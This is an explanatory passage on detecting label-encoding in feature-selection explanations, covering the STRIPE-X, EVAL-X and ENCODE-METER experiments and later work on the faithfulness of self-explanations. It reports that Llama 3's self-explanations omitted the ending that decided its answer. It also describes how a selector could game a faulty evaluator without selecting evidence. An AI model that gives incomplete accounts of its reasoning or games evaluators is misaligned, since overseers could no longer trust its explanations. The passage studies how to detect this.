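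Training a new classifier for every selector can take a lot of computation, so Puli and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require it. This version keeps the selected words, draws a label, and uses a generative model to write the rest of the text to fit both. It then checks whether the selector picks the same positions in the new text. If this happens more often with one label than with the other, the selector encodes the label. The result depends on how realistic the generated texts are.

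### Photographs of cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tested STRIPE-X on the images with two coloured patches and two photographs, where the colour determines which photograph gives the label. They trained their networks on 8,000 images and computed the scores on another 10,000.

| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
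| Always the bottom photograph | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Relevant photograph without the colour | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A colour patch whose position signals the label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranked two of the three encoding selections above the fixed one. STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69 and the other two selections above that value. STRIPE-X also flagged REAL-X, whose selections left out the colour.

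The score of −0.87 is closer to the threshold than it should be. The penalty was 0.46, so the estimate of ENCODE-METER must have been about 0.023 nats. If every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog and the two are equally common, the true value is much higher. A dog in the top photograph gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.75. This rises to 1 if the selector picked that photograph and falls to 0.5 if it didn't, so

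φ = H(0.75) − ½ H(1) − ½ H(0.5) ≈ 0.216

The estimate was therefore about a ninth of the true value. One likely reason is that the networks weren't very good at recognising the animals. Even with the colour and the relevant photograph, their average log-probability was −0.34, whereas a perfect classifier would get 0. With a weight of 5 instead of 20, the encoding selection would have scored about −0.5 and ranked above the fixed selection.

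### Movie reviews and Llama 3

STRIPE-X doesn't require a separate predictor, so it can also score words that a language model picks to explain its own answer. Puli and colleagues used it to score the words that Llama 3 selected from 10,000 short movie reviews. The model usually selected the adjective that described the movie, such as "hollow", but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. It did so even though the prompt included two worked examples that explained the role of the ending.

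To estimate the score, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, and kept only the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which gives

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below the threshold of −0.69. The result also depends much less on the weight than the photograph result does, because any weight above about 1.7 would have put the score below the threshold.

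It is less clear why the model left out the ending. The prompt called for every word the model had looked at but also for "as few words as possible", and Llama 3 may have followed the second instruction more closely. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, so the full response may have mentioned the ending even when the list of words didn't. Puli and colleagues suggest that getting explanations without encoding may require an extensive search over prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X.

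### Newer language models

No one seems to have published a STRIPE-X test of a newer language model. The closest recent work is *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), in which Teofili, Firmani and colleagues asked three language models whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera, and how much each word or field had contributed to the answer. Across ten datasets, these contribution scores were often unstable and only weakly faithful.

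They measure faithfulness by hiding the inputs with high scores and checking how much worse the model does. This helps find scores that have little to do with the decision, but it could miss an omission like Llama 3's. Hiding the word "hollow" would leave the model unable to judge the movie, so "hollow" would look like a faithful explanation even though it leaves out the ending.

Some explanation formats make the omission unavoidable. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on several explanation styles, including one that gives only the most influential word. In the Llama 3 reviews, a single word can't show both what the movie was like and why that adjective was the relevant one.

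More encouragingly, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations helped other models predict their behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The same approach would suit the movie reviews, although these explanations weren't selections of words. Someone who saw only "hollow" would probably expect, wrongly, the same answer after the ending changed.

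*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations, and points out that asking for an explanation may change the decision. This is less of a problem for STRIPE-X, which measures how the selected words relate to the label rather than how the model reached its answer.

### Choosing the weight

Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector if the weight is large enough. The proof compares the penalty with I(y; x), the information that the whole input gives about the label. An encoding selector is certain to score below every selector that doesn't encode if

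α > I(y; x) / φ

For the three coins, this is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6, so a weight of 20 is more than enough.

But the required weight depends on the selector, and φ can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the text fully determines a label with two equally common classes, I(y; x) is 0.69, and a weight of 20 guarantees detection only if φ is above 0.035. A selector that uses a code in a small share of texts could fall below this. No single weight works for every selector, so STRIPE-X with a fixed weight isn't strictly a strong detector.

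Raising the weight also magnifies errors in the estimate. In the cat and dog experiment, the selection of the colour and the relevant photograph lost 0.04 points to the penalty, even though it doesn't encode. With a weight of 200, it would have lost about 0.4 points and scored around −0.74, below the threshold.

### Errors in EVAL-X

The guarantee for EVAL-X also assumes that the model estimates probabilities correctly. Puli and colleagues construct a case with four inputs, where the label depends on the second and third, and the first and fourth are noise. Their faulty EVAL-X predicts 1 when given only the first input and 0 when given only the fourth. A selector can then compute the label and pick whichever noise input makes EVAL-X predict it. This selector gets the best possible EVAL-X score without selecting any evidence.

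ENCODE-METER would still detect this selector if the second classifier were accurate. Without the label, the classifier would give a probability of 0.5 that the selector picked the first input, and adding the label would move that probability to 0 or 1. The estimate would be 0.69 nats, and the STRIPE-X score would be about −13.9. Real errors may be harder to detect, because the same weakness could affect both models, as it may have with the photographs.

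### Long texts and many possible masks

All of these tests used only a few different selections. A selector that freely picks ten words from a review of 100 has about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible masks, so nearly every review may get a unique one. The classifier would then have only one example of each selection to learn from. The generative version has the same problem because the selector would almost never pick the same ten positions in a newly written text. This would make Hsia and colleagues' ten-word selections, which passed their EVAL-X accuracy test, hard to check.

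More data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because ENCODE-METER shrinks when a selector spreads its code over many masks. Compare two codes for reviews of 100 words, with equally common labels and selected words that are uninformative by themselves:

| Code | ENCODE-METER | Penalty with a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First word for positive, last word for negative | 0.69 | 13.9 |
| A random even position for positive, a random odd one for negative | 0.007 | 0.14 |

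The selection reveals the label perfectly in both cases. But ENCODE-METER depends on whether the selector picked one exact position, and with the second code it picks any given position only 1% of the time. Usually the selector did not pick that position, and knowing this reveals almost nothing about the label. If the selected words were useless, the second code would still score −0.83, below the threshold. But if they contained enough evidence for an EVAL-X score of −0.5, the selector could score about −0.64 and pass.

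One could avoid this with a simpler measure, by training a predictor on the selector's own choices and subtracting EVAL-X's average log-probability from that predictor's. With ideal models, this difference is also zero only when the selector doesn't encode. It is 0.12 for the three coins and 0.69 for both codes in the table. The new predictor could learn the rule about odd and even positions without learning every mask separately. But errors in EVAL-X would add to the difference, so a small difference would be weak evidence of encoding.

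Restricting what the selector can pick would also help. If it must choose one of ten sentences, there are only ten possible masks, and each should occur often enough for the classifier to learn from.

### Explanations made with the label in view

The selectors described so far receive only the text, but some explanation methods also use the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores for the inputs change with the class it is explaining. LIME is one example. Another is SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

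If such a method receives the true label, its selection can predict that label better than the full text does. Suppose the method can show two of the three coins. In 90% of cases, the coin that decides y matches y, so the method shows that coin and c. An ideal EVAL-X then gives y a probability of 0.9. In the other 10%, the method hides the misleading coin and shows c with the irrelevant coin, which gives y a probability of 0.5. The average log-probability is −0.16, compared with −0.33 for all three coins.

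In the 2023 paper's medical example, a discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission to hospital based on the full record is 55%. If the explanation uses other words from the summary but leaves out "denies", which points to a lower risk, the patient may appear to have an 80% chance.

This breaks the guarantee that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, since the proof assumes that the selection depends only on the input. Puli and colleagues leave extending their definition to such methods for future work. A selection that scores higher than the full text is a warning sign of a leak but doesn't prove one. Puli and colleagues point out that errors in the evaluating model caused the same pattern in the 2023 paper's experiment with retinal images.

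Using the predicted label instead of the true one prevents this inflation on average, because the prediction comes from the text. But it can still make individual predictions look too certain. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that gives a patient a 52% chance of dying. A busy clinician who reads only the passages that support this prediction could miss those that suggest the patient will survive.

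Their alternative is to choose inputs that keep every class's probability close to its value for the full text. For this patient, the selection should keep the chance of death near 52%. This makes it harder to hide evidence against the predicted class, but it doesn't prevent encoding. REAL-X works this way but still uses c to choose between a and b when it can select only one coin.
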